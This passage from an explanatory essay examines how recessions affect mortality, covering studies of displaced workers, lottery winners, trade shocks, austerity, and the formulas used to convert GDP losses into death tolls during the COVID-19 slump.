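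Brazil has unusually complete data. *Job Loss, Unemployment Insurance, and Health* (Amorim, Britto and colleagues, 2024) linked nationwide records of formal jobs, hospital stays and deaths from 2002 to 2018, and compared workers displaced in mass layoffs with similar workers who were not. Over the next eight years, displaced men were 23% more likely to die. The increase affected men of different ages, incomes and lengths of service. Accidents and violence accounted for about half of the increase, which reflects Brazil's high murder rate and may not apply elsewhere.

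Brazilian women who lost their jobs had no significant increase in mortality, although their incomes fell by as much as men's. *In Sickness and in Health*, a study of couples by Gathmann, Huttunen and colleagues, found a similar difference between the sexes. For every 100,000 men who lost their jobs, there were 1,100 additional deaths, 40% of them among the men's spouses. A woman's job loss had no such effect. Studies that follow only the workers therefore miss some of the deaths, but applying men's results to everyone who loses a job would overestimate the total. The overestimate matters for 2020, when many of the lost jobs were in restaurants, hotels and shops, which employ many women.

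### Starting work in a recession

Recessions can also harm people looking for their first job. In *Socio-Economic Decline and Death*, Schwandt and von Wachter (2020) studied Americans born between 1960 and 1967, who entered the labour market around the deep recession of 1982. Death certificates record where and when people were born but not where and when they started work, so the researchers estimated the unemployment rate that people from each state and birth year would typically have faced when they started work. They based these estimates on the schooling and migration patterns of neighbouring birth years, which also prevents bias from people who moved or stayed in education because jobs were scarce.

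For each extra percentage point of unemployment when people entered the job market, deaths at ages 19 and 20 fell by about 0.2 per 10,000, mainly because of fewer fatal accidents. There was no clear effect from the mid-twenties to the mid-thirties. Deaths then began to rise, and by age 49 there was about one extra death per 10,000 people, compared with a normal rate of roughly 31 per 10,000 in the late forties. The increase came from heart disease, liver disease, lung cancer and drug overdoses, while suicides did not change.

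A study that ended after ten years would have recorded the early benefit and missed the later harm. Finkelstein and colleagues' research on the Great Recession ends in 2016, which is too early to detect a similar effect among people who started work in 2008. Someone who was 20 in 2008 is only 38 in 2026.

The number of years of life lost is much less certain than the rise in deaths by age 49. The class of 1982 faced unemployment 3.9 percentage points higher than normal. Schwandt and von Wachter calculated that this shortened life expectancy by 0.6 months if the effect stopped at age 49, 5.9 months if it kept growing in a straight line, and 8.9 months if death rates stayed 2% higher for each extra point of unemployment. These figures differ nearly fifteenfold, and the main estimate of six to nine months depends mostly on deaths at ages that nobody in the study had reached. Schwandt and von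 Wachter argue, reasonably, that the effect is more likely to last than to stop suddenly, since mortality was still rising in the late forties.

The rise in midlife deaths also comes mainly from one recession, and the people affected reached their forties during the opioid epidemic. The result held up when Schwandt and von Wachter adjusted for regional trends, current unemployment and the decline of manufacturing. But their comparison between states, like others of its kind, would miss any effect a recession had on a whole generation nationwide.

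### Does losing money cause the deaths?

In most countries, people with higher incomes have lower death rates, a pattern called the income gradient in mortality. If higher income itself lowers death rates, a recession that makes a country poorer should eventually cause deaths. But poor health also reduces income, and factors such as education affect both health and income.

Lotteries allow a cleaner test because they hand out money at random. *Wealth, Health, and Child Development* (Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, 2016) used three samples of Swedish lottery players who had won almost $1 billion in total. One lottery was attached to savings accounts that paid prizes instead of interest, and about half of all Swedes had one, so its players were fairly typical. About three-quarters of the prize money came in amounts between $20,000 and $800,000, or one to 40 years of typical disposable income.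 The study compared players who had the same chance of winning and tracked deaths for up to 24 years.

They found no evidence that winning money affected adult mortality. Their data ruled out an effect on deaths within ten years even one-sixth as large as the usual association between wealth and mortality. For example, if people with a given amount of extra wealth usually have a 12% lower death rate, the money itself causes less than two percentage points of that difference. Prizes may have slightly reduced the use of drugs for anxiety and sleeplessness.

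The Swedish results weaken one explanation for the deaths in Pennsylvania, that displaced workers died because they earned less. Sullivan and von Wachter found that men with 10% lower average earnings had a death rate about 5% higher. Displacement cut long-run earnings by 15% to 20%, which would imply a 7.5% to 10% rise in mortality, more than half of displacement's long-run effect. They warned that the relationship between earnings and mortality might not be causal. If a sixth of it were causal, the most the Swedish results would allow, lost earnings would raise mortality by less than 2%.

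The lottery results have limits too. Winning money may not have the opposite effect of losing it, and Swedes already have public health care and generous benefits, so extra money may do little for their health. Cesarini and colleagues limit their conclusion to affluent countries with extensive safety nets. Unlike lottery winners, people who lose their jobs often lose their daily routine or status too. The Brazilian results suggest that these losses matter. Women there lost as much income as men without dying at higher rates, and men with small expected income losses suffered about as much harm as men with large ones. Job loss may well kill some people mainly for reasons other than lost income.

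### Chinese imports and drug overdoses

Pierce and Schott (2020), in *Trade Liberalization and Mortality*, examined what happens when an industry declines for good. Before October 2000, the United States renewed its low tariffs on Chinese goods one year at a time. Without renewal, they would have jumped to levels set in 1930. A new law removed this threat, and imports grew fastest in the industries where the threatened increase had been largest. Tariffs set 70 years earlier largely determined which industries those were, so recent troubles in an industry or its towns are unlikely to explain the results.

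In the 2018 draft, Pierce and Schott compared a county at the 75th percentile of exposure with one at the 25th. After the law passed, annual overdose deaths per 100,000 people rose by 2 to 3 more in the more exposed county. That is 40% to 60% of the national average in 2000, which was 5. The increase was mainly among white people of working age. Before the law, overdose deaths in the two kinds of county had followed similar trends.

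The results for other causes of death differ between versions of the paper. In 2016, Pierce and Schott reported more suicides and fewer fatal heart attacks in exposed counties, but in 2018 they found little relationship with suicide. A fall of about 1% in deaths from heart and circulatory disease would offset the extra overdose deaths, so total deaths may not have risen. The similar study of the North American trade agreement did find a rise in total deaths, which makes it stronger evidence that a permanent loss of industry can raise mortality.

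### How job losers can die while total deaths fall

In a hypothetical town of 100,000 people, 800 die in a normal year. Then a recession hits, and 2,000 residents lose their jobs. If half of the residents are in the labour force, the unemployment rate rises by four percentage points. At the figure of 0.5% fewer deaths per point, total deaths fall by 2%, to 784.

The 2,000 workers are younger than the average resident, and normally eight of them would die in a year, or 4 per 1,000. If losing their jobs raises their death rate by 75%, the middle of Sullivan and von Wachter's range, 14 would die instead.

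| Group | People | Deaths in a normal year | Deaths in the recession | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost their jobs | 2,000 | 8 | 14 | +6 |
| Everyone else | 98,000 | 792 | 770 | −22 |
| Whole town | 100,000 | 800 | 784 | −16 |

Deaths among everyone else would need to fall by only 2.8% to produce this total, and a fall of 0.8% would stop total deaths from rising. Sullivan and von Wachter explain the two findings similarly. An ordinary worker in a recession loses little lifetime income and gains some free time, while a displaced worker loses a lot of income and, after finding a new job, has no more free time than before.

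Counting deaths over a longer period can change the balance. At the death rates in the Pennsylvania table, about 50 more of the 2,000 workers would die within 20 years than if they had kept their jobs. The recession therefore eventually causes more deaths than it prevents if the town's annual deaths stay 16 lower for less than about three years. Finkelstein and colleagues' central estimate suggests that the reduction lasts ten years, in which case the recession prevents far more deaths than it causes.

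Counting years of life makes the recession look worse, because the job losers are younger. If each of the 2,000 job losers loses 1.0 to 1.5 years, the total is 2,000 to 3,000 life-years. If each of the 22 deaths averted annually among other residents saves ten years, they gain 220 life-years a year, which would offset the loss in 9 to 14 years. But most people who lose their jobs in a recession are not like the long-serving men in Pennsylvania. If only a quarter of the 2,000 suffer this much harm and the rest suffer none, the gains offset the loss in two to four years. Researchers are unsure of both this share and how long the wider benefit lasts. Deaths could therefore fall during a recession that still causes a net loss of life in the long run.

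### Recessions in poorer countries

During a recession in a poor country, families with no savings may go without food or medicine, and clinics may run out of supplies. Such direct harm is rare in rich countries. Sarah Baird, Jed Friedman and Norbert Schady studied household survey data on 1.7 million births in 59 developing countries. In *Aggregate Income Shocks and Infant Mortality* (2011), they report that infant mortality rose substantially when national income per person fell. Girls' death rates rose more than boys', which suggests that some families protected their sons first.

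An earlier version, *Infant mortality over the business cycle in the developing world* (2007), roughly estimates that large economic contractions had caused more than a million additional infant deaths since 1980. The link between contractions and infant deaths was strongest in deep slumps. But wars and droughts shrink economies and also kill infants, so some of these deaths would have occurred even if incomes had not fallen.

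Another bias works in the opposite direction. Bhalotra (2009), who studied infant deaths in India, points out that recessions change which babies are born. If women whose babies would be at high risk postpone pregnancy or miscarry more often in bad times, the babies born in a recession are at lower risk than usual. Comparing infant death rates then understates the harm and leaves out the miscarriages.

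Evidence on adults is thinner, but Brazil differs clearly from the American pattern. Amorim and colleagues note that in recent decades its death rates have risen when employment fell. Thomas Hone and colleagues studied 5,565 Brazilian municipalities between 2012 and 2017, a period that included a severe recession (*The Lancet Global Health*, 2019). They found that each percentage-point rise in unemployment was associated with 0.50 more adult deaths per 100,000 people per quarter, mainly from cancer and heart disease. They attributed about 31,000 deaths to the rise in unemployment.

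Hone and colleagues gave an interval of roughly 29,700 to 33,100 for that total, which looks much too narrow. The interval for the effect of one percentage point ran from 0.09 to 0.91, a tenfold range. If the total is proportional to that effect, it could be anywhere from about 6,000 to 57,000. The data still support a rise in deaths over a fall, but the size of the rise is very uncertain.

In *The recession-mortality nexus and Covid-19* (2020), Doerr and Hofmann, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, report that across many countries death rates stay high for several years after a recession, especially in developing economies. The criticism about the former Soviet bloc is a reason for caution about the size of the effect, but the evidence on infant deaths and the Brazilian data come from other places and also suggest that downturns increase deaths.

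Doerr and Hofmann also observed that countries with larger expected falls in GDP in 2020 had more excess deaths beyond their official COVID-19 tolls. This is weak evidence that the recession caused those deaths, because a country with a severe epidemic and little testing would have both a deep slump and many undiagnosed COVID-19 deaths.

### What cushions the harm

The same fall in output could cause many deaths in one country and few in another if the harm depends on how governments support people. The clearest evidence is for unemployment benefits. *The Mitigating Effects of Unemployment Insurance on Short-Run Mortality* (Hill, Regmi and Swensen, 2026) studied American counties from 1995 to 2010. Suicides among people aged 25 to 54 rose sharply in the quarter after a mass layoff, but the increase was more than a quarter smaller in states whose maximum weekly benefit was about $100 higher.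 The study found no effect of layoffs or benefits on overdose deaths. The overdose deaths after the change in trade policy may have resulted from years of local decline, and a study of the few months after a layoff would not detect such a slow effect.

Amorim and colleagues compared Brazilian workers whose dismissal dates fell just on either side of a cutoff for unemployment benefits. For men over 35, benefits prevented most of the increase in hospital admissions for accidents and assaults in the first year. The evidence that benefits also reduced deaths from these causes was weaker, and they had no clear effect on deaths from illness. These results are compatible with the Swedish lottery study, because replacing a lost wage for a few months is different from giving a windfall to someone whose income is secure.

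Access to health care probably also protects people, particularly in the United States, where they often lose their insurance along with their job. Sullivan and von Wachter had no data on insurance, so they could not estimate how much this mattered. Free care does not prevent all the harm, though. In Brazil, which has a free public health system, men who had no private insurance to lose suffered about as much as men who had it.

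Generous welfare systems don't always prevent deaths after job loss. Studies in the Netherlands and Sweden, which both have such systems, found higher mortality after workplaces closed. But Hill and colleagues cite a recent Dutch study that found more evidence of short-term improvements in health after unexpected job loss, perhaps because generous benefits let people recover from stressful work. In Brazil, Hone and colleagues found no significant rise in deaths in municipalities that spent more on health and social protection. Those municipalities may also differ in other ways, such as having better-run services, so higher spending may not fully explain the result.

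### The argument about austerity

David Stuckler, a sociologist, and Sanjay Basu, a doctor and epidemiologist, made the strongest case that policy matters. They argued in *The Body Economic* (2013) that recessions need not kill, but that austerity, meaning deep cuts in public spending after a crisis, often does. They mainly contrasted Greece with Iceland after 2008. Greece cut its health budget deeply, and HIV infections then rose sharply among people who injected drugs, while programmes supplying clean needles fell far short of need. Iceland had an enormous banking collapse but protected its health and welfare systems, and its people's health hardly suffered.

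The argument builds on a 2009 study in *The Lancet* by Stuckler, Basu and colleagues, which covered 26 European countries from 1970 to 2007. Suicides among people under 65 rose by 0.79% for each percentage-point increase in unemployment, but less in countries that spent more on helping people back to work. Total mortality did not consistently rise, which is compatible with Ruhm's evidence.

Critics object that governments usually cut most where the slump is worst, so the effects of the cuts and the slump are hard to separate. Greece lost about a quarter of its output, far more than Iceland. Iceland also cut its budget substantially under a programme with the International Monetary Fund, so it is an awkward example of a country that rejected austerity. Stuckler and Basu can reply that deaths depend on which services a government protects, but that claim is narrower than their book's subtitle,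 *Why Austerity Kills*.

Stuckler and two other colleagues reported in 2009 that rapid privatisation had increased deaths among working-age men in the former communist countries. The economists John Earle and Scott Gehlbach reanalysed the data and found that the link disappeared under other reasonable assumptions, for example about how soon privatisation would affect deaths. Such small choices can change the result because there are so few countries to compare.

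The case against particular cuts is much stronger than the case that austerity explains most of the difference in total deaths between countries. Clean needles prevent HIV infections, for example, so withdrawing them during an outbreak will cause more. Still, if public spending affects deaths even moderately, predicting deaths from a recession requires predicting what governments will do in the years that follow, as well as how much output will be lost.

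## Turning lost income into a number of deaths

Some of the largest estimates of recession deaths published in 2020 came from formulas and models that convert an economic loss directly into deaths. One method divides lost income by a fixed sum per death. Another infers lost years of life from the link between national income and life expectancy, and a third projects deaths from a rise in unemployment. For the United States in 2020, such methods gave estimates from about 2,000 deaths to almost a million.

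### The cost per induced death

Economists developed the first method to judge safety regulations. A rule that makes buildings safer also costs money, and people with less money may die sooner. The cost per induced death is the loss of income assumed to lead to one additional death. Ralph Keeney, an American decision analyst, estimated it in 1990 from the income gradient in mortality. When researchers use it to predict recession deaths, they rely on four premises:

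1. People with lower incomes have higher death rates, and the lower income causes the difference.
2. Someone who loses income takes on the death rate of people who already live on the lower income.
3. Each million dollars lost causes the same number of deaths, however large the total loss.
4. Nobody replaces the lost income.

If all four hold, then

recession deaths = lost income ÷ cost per induced death

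Suppose that people who earn $50,000 a year have a death rate of 4 per 1,000, and people of the same age who earn $40,000 have a rate of 5 per 1,000. If the lower income causes the difference, one additional person will die when 1,000 people each lose $10,000. The cost per induced death is then $10 million.

*Lives saved and lost in the first six month* (Yakusheva, van den Broek-Altenburg and colleagues, 2022) collects seven published estimates to compare recession deaths with virus deaths. The table gives these estimates in 2020 dollars. The result depends on who loses the income, because losing $1,000 raises the risk of death more for a poor person than for a rich one. Some estimates assume that everyone loses the same share of income, and others assume that richer people lose a larger share.

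| Data | Comparison | Same share for all | Larger share for the rich |
|---|---|---|---|
| White American adults, 1970 (Keeney's 1990 estimate) | Income groups | $9.8m | $22.5m |
| American adults, 1979–1985 (Keeney's 1997 estimate) | Income groups | $9.1m | $25.1m |
| Keeney's 1997 estimate, rescaled to Australia | Income groups | $15.4m | $38.5m |
| American men aged 58–62 in 1969 | Individuals | – | $23.9m |
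| American men aged 45–59 in 1966 | Individuals | $12.5m | $17.0m |
| Swedish adults, 1980–1986 | Individuals | $10.8m | $16.0m |
| Norway, 1946–1995 | Periods | $11.9m | – |

The lowest and highest values, $9.1 million and $38.5 million, both come from Keeney's 1997 analysis. Much of the fourfold range therefore comes from different assumptions about who loses the money, so the range is a poor measure of how well different studies agree.

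Broughel and Kotrous (2021), in *The benefits of coronavirus suppression*, used a much higher value of $111 million, from earlier work by Broughel and the economist Kip Viscusi. Broughel and Viscusi did not use the income gradient. According to the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, their method counts only deaths caused when people with less income spend less on their own health and safety. *The Mortality Cost of Expenditures* gives a range of $83.1 million to $133.8 million for 2019.

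This method gives such a high value because households cut safety spending by only part of the income they lose. Suppose they prevent one death for every $11.3 million they spend on safety, and cut this spending by ten cents for each dollar of lost income. A loss of $113 million then causes one additional death. The income gradient gives a lower value because it attributes the whole difference in death rates between rich and poor to income, including any part that comes from education or from illness that stops people working. The spending method may instead give too high a value, because it leaves out harm such as heavy drinking after a job loss.

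The table shows what these values imply for a loss of $1 trillion.

| Cost per induced death | Deaths from a $1 trillion loss |
|---|---|
| $9.1 million | 110,000 |
| $38.5 million | 26,000 |
| $111 million | 9,000 |

The size of the loss is uncertain too. Yakusheva and colleagues used $2.23 trillion for the first half of 2020, but Broughel and Kotrous report that American output was just under $800 billion lower in all of 2020 than in 2019. The US government reports quarterly output at an annual rate, which probably explains why the first figure is so large. At one death per $9.1 million lost, the two figures imply 245,000 and 88,000 deaths.

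Broughel and Kotrous also tried to separate the cost of government orders from the cost of voluntary caution. They estimated that the orders cost $5.1 billion a day for 42 to 65 days, or $214 billion to $332 billion in total, which implies 1,900 to 3,000 deaths. But the orders also preserved some income by preventing illness and death. When they counted that income at the same $111 million per death, they estimated that the orders' net effect on income saved 2,700 to 4,900 lives. This result depends on their assumption that 1.1 to 1.2 million Americans would have died of COVID-19 without the orders. Whether the method shows lives lost or saved can therefore depend on what would have happened to the economy in an uncontrolled epidemic.

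### Philip Thomas's 6.4% limit

Philip Thomas's claim that a fall of more than 6.4% in British GDP would cost more life than it saved came from a method for judging spending on safety. Thomas (2020), in *J-value assessment of how best to combat Covid-19*, calculated that Britain should be willing to spend up to £248,209 to give one person an additional year of life. At that price, preventing the loss of five million life-years would be worth about £1.2 trillion, more than half of Britain's annual output. Thomas recognised that spending on this scale could shrink the economy enough to shorten lives, so he added a limit on the fall in GDP. The argument for the limit has four premises:

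1. Across countries, life expectancy rises with GDP per head along a known curve.
2. Higher income causes the longer lives, because people spend part of it on staying alive.
3. A country that becomes poorer moves back down the same curve.
4. The restrictions cause the fall in GDP.

It follows that restrictions do more harm than good once the fall in GDP takes more years of life than the restrictions save. The curve is

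new life expectancy ÷ old life expectancy = (new GDP per head ÷ old GDP per head)^0.09

Thomas reports a correlation of 0.77 between the curve's predictions and actual life expectancy in 180 countries, and 0.89 in 162 countries. He also cited the financial crisis as evidence, writing in The Spectator in autumn 2020 that British GDP per head had fallen by 6% in the 2008 crash and that his method accounted for the stall in life expectancy a couple of years later.

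The 6.4% limit depends heavily on how long GDP stays low. Thomas put the average remaining life expectancy in Britain at 41.8 years. Under the formula, a permanent 6.4% fall in GDP per head would reduce this by about 0.6%, or three months per person, which comes to 16.6 million life-years for 67 million people. An epidemic that killed 500,000 people with ten years left to live would cause a loss of only five million life-years. A permanent fall in GDP per head of about 2% would cause the same loss. If GDP stayed low for only five years, and the lost life shrank in proportion, the fall would have to be about 15% to match the epidemic. A limit of 6.4% would be right if GDP stayed low for about 13 years.

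The fourth premise is also too strong, because people would have cut their spending even without orders. But the argument depends mostly on the third. The slides for Thomas's 2023 seminar, *Economic Lessons From The J value For Covid Response* (Z-Yen FS Club), state that lockdowns reduce GDP per head "and so must reduce life expectancy". A comparison between countries can't establish this, because rich countries have spent decades building hospitals and water systems and educating their people, and a country keeps most of those gains when its GDP falls for a year or two.

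### Jonathan Portes's reply

Jonathan Portes, an economist at King's College London, argued in March 2020 that Britain faced no direct trade-off between lives and the economy, as he recalled in Byline Times (2021). In *PANDEMONICS* (2020), he argued that a health crisis need not become an economic depression.

Portes also responded to Thomas's main historical example, the financial crisis. According to Byline Times (2020), he wrote that the government's choice of austerity, rather than the sharp fall in GDP in 2008–2009, reduced life expectancy for the poorest people over the next decade. If he is right, a government could let GDP fall for a year and avoid most of the deaths by supporting people afterwards.

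European data offer some support for Portes. *The long-term effect of the Great Recession on European mortality* found that the extra gain in life expectancy in countries hit harder by the 2008 crisis lasted until 2019. In Italy, unemployment rose only moderately, but the crisis badly damaged public finances and the government held down health spending. *The Effect of the Great Recession on Italian Life Expectancy* (Salinari, Benassi and Carboni, 2023), which shares two authors with the earlier paper, estimated that after ten years Italian life expectancy was almost a year lower than it would have been without the crisis.

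The Italian result fits Portes's explanation, but it measures the effect of the whole crisis, not of the cuts alone. Thomas could reply that a deep recession reduces tax revenue and makes cuts more likely, so some deaths from austerity still result from the fall in GDP. Portes is right, however, that this link depends on political decisions, which a formula containing only GDP can't predict.

Other objections were less careful. Novara Media's *More People Won’t Die Because of a Recession Than Because of Coronavirus* pointed out that Cubans live longer than Americans despite much lower incomes. One exception does not refute a correlation across 180 countries. The article also attributed 130,000 deaths to British austerity and argued that even a repeat of this would not support Thomas's claim. But Thomas was counting years of life, so comparing deaths alone can't show whether the claim is true.

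### A projection from past unemployment

The largest of these American tolls came from a statistical model of unemployment and mortality. Bianchi, Bianchi and Song (2020), in *The Long-Term Impact of the COVID-19 Unemployment Shock on Life Expectancy*, projected 0.89 million additional deaths over 15 years and 1.37 million over 20. The projection needs these premises:

1. In past American data, death rates rose after unexpected increases in unemployment.
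2. The unemployment, or the wider slump that it stands for, caused those deaths.
3. Each percentage point of unexpected unemployment in 2020 will have the same effect as in earlier recessions.
4. Unemployment will fade as slowly as before, and governments will respond much as they did before.

The model is a vector autoregression, which predicts several series from their own recent values. Bianchi and colleagues used annual American data from 1950 to 2017 on the unemployment rate, the growth of life expectancy and the growth of the death rate, adjusted for age. In simplified form, the model is

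this year's values = constants + coefficients × last year's values + shocks

A shock is the part of a year's value that the model did not predict. When unemployment and mortality both change unexpectedly in the same year, we can't tell from the data which affected the other. Bianchi and colleagues therefore assumed that an unemployment shock begins to affect deaths only in the following year. They put the shock of 2020 at 2.68 percentage points, about three times a typical one, and ran the model with and without it. They then used official population projections to convert the difference in death rates into deaths.

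Bianchi and colleagues revised the estimates in September 2021. The table compares the two versions, with 90% credible intervals in brackets.

| Estimate | December 2020 | September 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Additional deaths over 15 years | 0.89m (0.18m to 1.84m) | 0.84m (0.19m to 1.83m) |
| Additional deaths over 20 years | 1.37m (0.27m to 2.98m) | 1.22m (0.28m to 2.69m) |
| Rise in the death rate after 15 years | 3.0% (0.6% to 6.8%) | 2.4% (0.6% to 5.7%) |
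| Fall in life expectancy after 15 years | 0.50% (−0.01% to 1.25%) | 0.83% (0.00% to 2.27%) |
| Rise in white men's death rate after 15 years | 4.1% | 3.2% |
| Rise in white women's death rate after 15 years | 3.4% | 4.4% |

The upper end of each interval for deaths is about ten times the lower end. The intervals account for uncertainty in the model's coefficients and in the size of the shock, but not for the possibility that something else caused the past deaths. The revision barely changed the total, but it made the rise in the death rate smaller and the fall in life expectancy larger, although the two measure nearly the same thing. The group with the larger increase in mortality also changed from white men to white women.

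Most of the projected deaths come long after the recession, with only 0.12 million of the 0.89 million occurring in the first five years. This is partly because the model relates unemployment to the growth of the death rate. A few years of unusually high growth leave the death rate higher from then on, even after unemployment recovers, so a longer projection adds more deaths.

The main assumption about timing also rules out the short-term fall in deaths that Ruhm and others found. Bianchi and colleagues therefore also tested a model in which unemployment could affect deaths in the same year. In the 2020 version, deaths fell at first and rose after two or three years. In the 2021 version, the initial fall appeared only in some groups and was very uncertain. Both versions still found a long-run rise, and Bianchi and colleagues suggest that an early fall followed by a later rise could reconcile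 their findings with earlier ones. But the growth of the death rate peaked three or four years after a shock, so comparable harm from the Great Recession should have appeared by about 2013. Finkelstein and colleagues' central estimate still showed lower death rates in the harder-hit areas from 2010 to 2016.

The model can detect nationwide harm that comparisons between areas miss, but it shares the main weakness of Brenner's work, which is that it relies on one country's few recessions. The results by cause of death make this a concern. Fifteen years after a one-point unemployment shock, deaths from accidents were 5.9% higher (interval 3.3% to 12.2%). Bianchi and colleagues suggest careless driving and accidents at home as explanations, although Ruhm found fewer road deaths in recessions. Accidental deaths also include most drug overdoses, which rose steeply in the years after 2008, so the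 model's estimate may attribute part of the opioid epidemic to the Great Recession. Reassuringly, there was no clear effect on cancer deaths, as in Finkelstein and colleagues' study.

A Swedish estimate suggests that Bianchi and colleagues' projection of 460,000 deaths over ten years is too high. Rosén and Stenbeck (2020), in *Interventions to suppress the coronavirus pandemic will increase unemployment*, calculated that 100,000 more unemployed people would lead to about 1,800 premature deaths over nine years. In the United States, a rise in unemployment of 2.68 percentage points is about 4.2 million people, which would mean about 76,000 deaths at the Swedish rate. If that rate applies, most of the deaths Bianchi and colleagues projected would have to occur among people who had not lost their jobs.

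Bianchi and colleagues wrote that lockdowns save lives, that part of the slump came from voluntary caution, and that governments should combine restrictions with economic and medical support. They did not present their projection as a case against lockdowns. They published the study in a journal in 2023, but the tenfold interval and the doubts about cause make its figure of 0.89 million deaths a weak basis for prediction.

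### Whether economic loss causes the deaths

All three methods assume that the link between economic conditions and mortality is causal. For income, the best support for this comes from the studies that followed individuals. Two of them adjusted for health, education and family circumstances, among other things, and still found a cost per induced death of $10.8 million to $17.0 million. If illness were the main reason poorer people die sooner, adjusting for health should have weakened the link more. Infant deaths rise in poor countries when incomes fall, which also suggests that income affects mortality there.

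The Swedish lottery study is stronger evidence against a large effect in rich countries. It ruled out an effect even one-sixth as large as the usual association between wealth and mortality. If only a sixth of the income gradient were causal, the cost per induced death would rise from $9.1–38.5 million to $55–231 million, and a $1 trillion loss would cause between 4,000 and 18,000 deaths. The $111 million value falls within this higher cost range, although it comes from a different method.

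This suggests that the dollars lost in a recession are a poor measure of the deaths it causes, but it doesn't set an upper limit on those deaths, since losing a job may kill for reasons other than lost income. Two recessions with the same fall in output could have very different death tolls if one put many men out of jobs they had held for years and the other mainly reduced profits.

### Temporary and lasting losses

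Keeney's method compares people whose incomes may have differed for decades, and Thomas's compares countries that have been rich or poor for even longer. The 2020 recession was much shorter. American unemployment fell from 14.7% in April to 6.7% in November, according to Bianchi and colleagues.

A brief loss of income probably does less harm per dollar than a lasting one, because savings and credit let many people get through a bad year without going short of food or medicine. A short loss could still cause the number of deaths that the income gradient implies if twenty years on a lower income did twenty times as much harm as one year. Dividing a single year's loss by the cost per induced death would then give the right total, with the deaths spread over later years. Yakusheva and colleagues acknowledge that the studies they used do not clearly separate long-term differences in income from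 short-term changes.

The evidence that temporary shocks do lasting harm comes mainly from studies of particular groups. Men in Pennsylvania who were laid off still had higher death rates 20 years later, and Americans who started work around 1982 had higher death rates in their forties. Yakusheva and colleagues also cite research linking unstable incomes to heart disease and higher mortality. However, one study in Ruhm's review linked temporary increases in income to higher mortality across whole populations.

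Duration affects the estimates for the unemployed too. Rosén and Stenbeck's estimate fell from 1,800 deaths to about 800 when they assumed the recession would last four years. The two tolls differ by close to the ratio of four years to nine. An estimate that treats a temporary loss as permanent is therefore likely to be too high, although deaths among people who never recover their careers keep the true toll above zero.

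### Whether deaths rise in proportion to the loss

Bianchi and colleagues' model is linear, so a shock three times the typical size has three times the typical effect. Few recessions since 1950 have been deep enough to test this. The best evidence for proportional effects comes from Finkelstein and colleagues, who found that each percentage-point rise in unemployment had a similar effect in areas with large and small shocks. But that effect was a fall in deaths, whereas Bianchi and colleagues' model predicts a rise.

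Cutler and colleagues found that small recessions lower mortality while large ones raise it, which counts against the assumption that deaths rise in proportion to the size of a recession. If that is right, a proportional formula based on the average of mild recessions could badly underestimate deaths in a severe one.

The number of deaths also depends on who loses the income. In Keeney's 1997 estimates, a loss that falls equally on all incomes causes nearly three times as many deaths per dollar as one that falls more heavily on the rich. In 2020, job losses fell mainly on low-paid workers, so Yakusheva and colleagues thought the true number of deaths might be near the upper end of their range. This assumes that lost wages were not replaced.

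### Government support

The income gradient relates deaths to people's own incomes, but most estimates of recession deaths start from a fall in GDP. If GDP falls by $1 trillion and the government pays households $1 trillion, household income has not fallen, and the formula should give no immediate deaths. Taxpayers may have to repay the money later, but a government can place more of that burden on richer people, which lowers the number of deaths per dollar. Yakusheva and colleagues accept that American relief spending may have made their estimate of deaths too high.

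Bianchi and colleagues' model includes government support indirectly, because past governments also paid benefits. The model assumes that support in 2020 would work about as well as it had on average since 1950. The researchers acknowledge that a faster recovery or different policies could change the death toll, and that this was the first recession since the Affordable Care Act of 2010 made it easier for Americans to keep health insurance after losing a job. They add that the toll could also be higher for reasons such as missed medical care during the lockdown.

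Support also seems to prevent some kinds of death more than others. Unemployment benefits reduced suicides after American layoffs but had no clear effect on deaths from illness in Brazil. A single discount applied to GDP losses could not account for this difference.

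## Deaths from other causes after 2020

American unemployment reached 14.7% in April 2020, the highest rate since the Great Depression, so deaths in the following years can help test predictions about deaths from the recession. Deaths from causes other than COVID-19 rose in the United States by roughly 100,000 a year in 2020 and 2021. But suicides fell at first, and most of the causes that increased did not rise and fall with unemployment. In Australia and New Zealand, which had restrictions and a downturn but few COVID-19 infections before 2022, total deaths stayed at or below normal.

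### What forecasters expected

Many American predictions concerned "deaths of despair", a term for deaths from suicide, drugs and alcohol. In May 2020, the Well Being Trust and the Robert Graham Center projected 75,000 additional deaths of despair over the decade, as STAT reported. Their estimates ranged from about 27,000 if the economy recovered quickly to 154,000 if it stayed weak. Alex Azar, the US health secretary, wrote that the economic crisis would "likely cause tens of thousands of excess deaths" from suicides and opioid overdoses.

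Deaton and his fellow economist Anne Case, who had written a book on deaths of despair, disputed these figures in a Newsday article. The rate of such deaths had risen from 30.5 per 100,000 people in 2007 to 31.9 in 2010 and 44.4 in 2018, so it rose faster in the recovery than in the Great Recession. Case and Deaton thought a wave of these deaths "highly unlikely".

A team at the University of California, San Francisco, made a broader prediction that the jump in unemployment in spring 2020 would lead to 30,231 excess deaths among people aged 25 to 64 (*Study Estimates Excess Deaths in US from COVID-19 Pandemic Unemployment*, 2021). The research on procyclical mortality instead suggested that there would be fewer deaths in total.

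### American deaths by cause

Li, Li and Adair (2025), in *The impact of the pandemic on non-COVID-19 causes of death*, used every American death certificate from 2010 to 2021. They projected the 2010–2019 trend into 2020 and 2021 and compared it with the deaths recorded in those years. The table compares their results with the usual pattern during recessions in rich countries.

| Cause | Usual change in a recession | Men, 2020–21 | Women, 2020–21 |
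|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide | Rises, though not in every study | −4.4% | −16.7% |
| Drug use disorders | Disputed | +13.2% | +11.9% |
| Alcohol-related conditions | Disputed | +18.0% | +16.1% |
| Transport accidents | Falls | +10.0% | +6.3% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | Falls (heart disease as a whole) | +25.7% | +28.9% |
| Cancer | Little change | +3.5% | +3.6% |
| Influenza | Falls slightly | −79.8% | −82.2% |

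Li and colleagues counted a cause wherever it appeared on the death certificate, even if the doctor thought something else had started the chain of events that led to death. The rows for heart disease and cancer therefore include many people who had those diseases but died of COVID-19.

### Suicide

The American suicide rate fell by 5% between 2018 and 2020, then climbed to 14.3 per 100,000 in 2022, the highest since 1941, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Suicide rate falls slightly in 2024* (2025). KFF's *Suicide Deaths* (2026) reports that the number of suicides peaked at 49,476 in 2022 and was 48,789 in 2025. Suicides were low when unemployment was at its worst and high after most people had gone back to work. A delayed effect of the recession could produce this pattern, but so could many other things, including the spread of gun ownership. The count may also miss some suicides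 that officials recorded as accidental overdoses.

The 16.7% fall in suicides among American women is probably an overestimate, because it is measured against a straight trend through the 2010s. Suicides rose for most of that decade but began to fall in 2019, before the pandemic, and a straight trend misses that decline.

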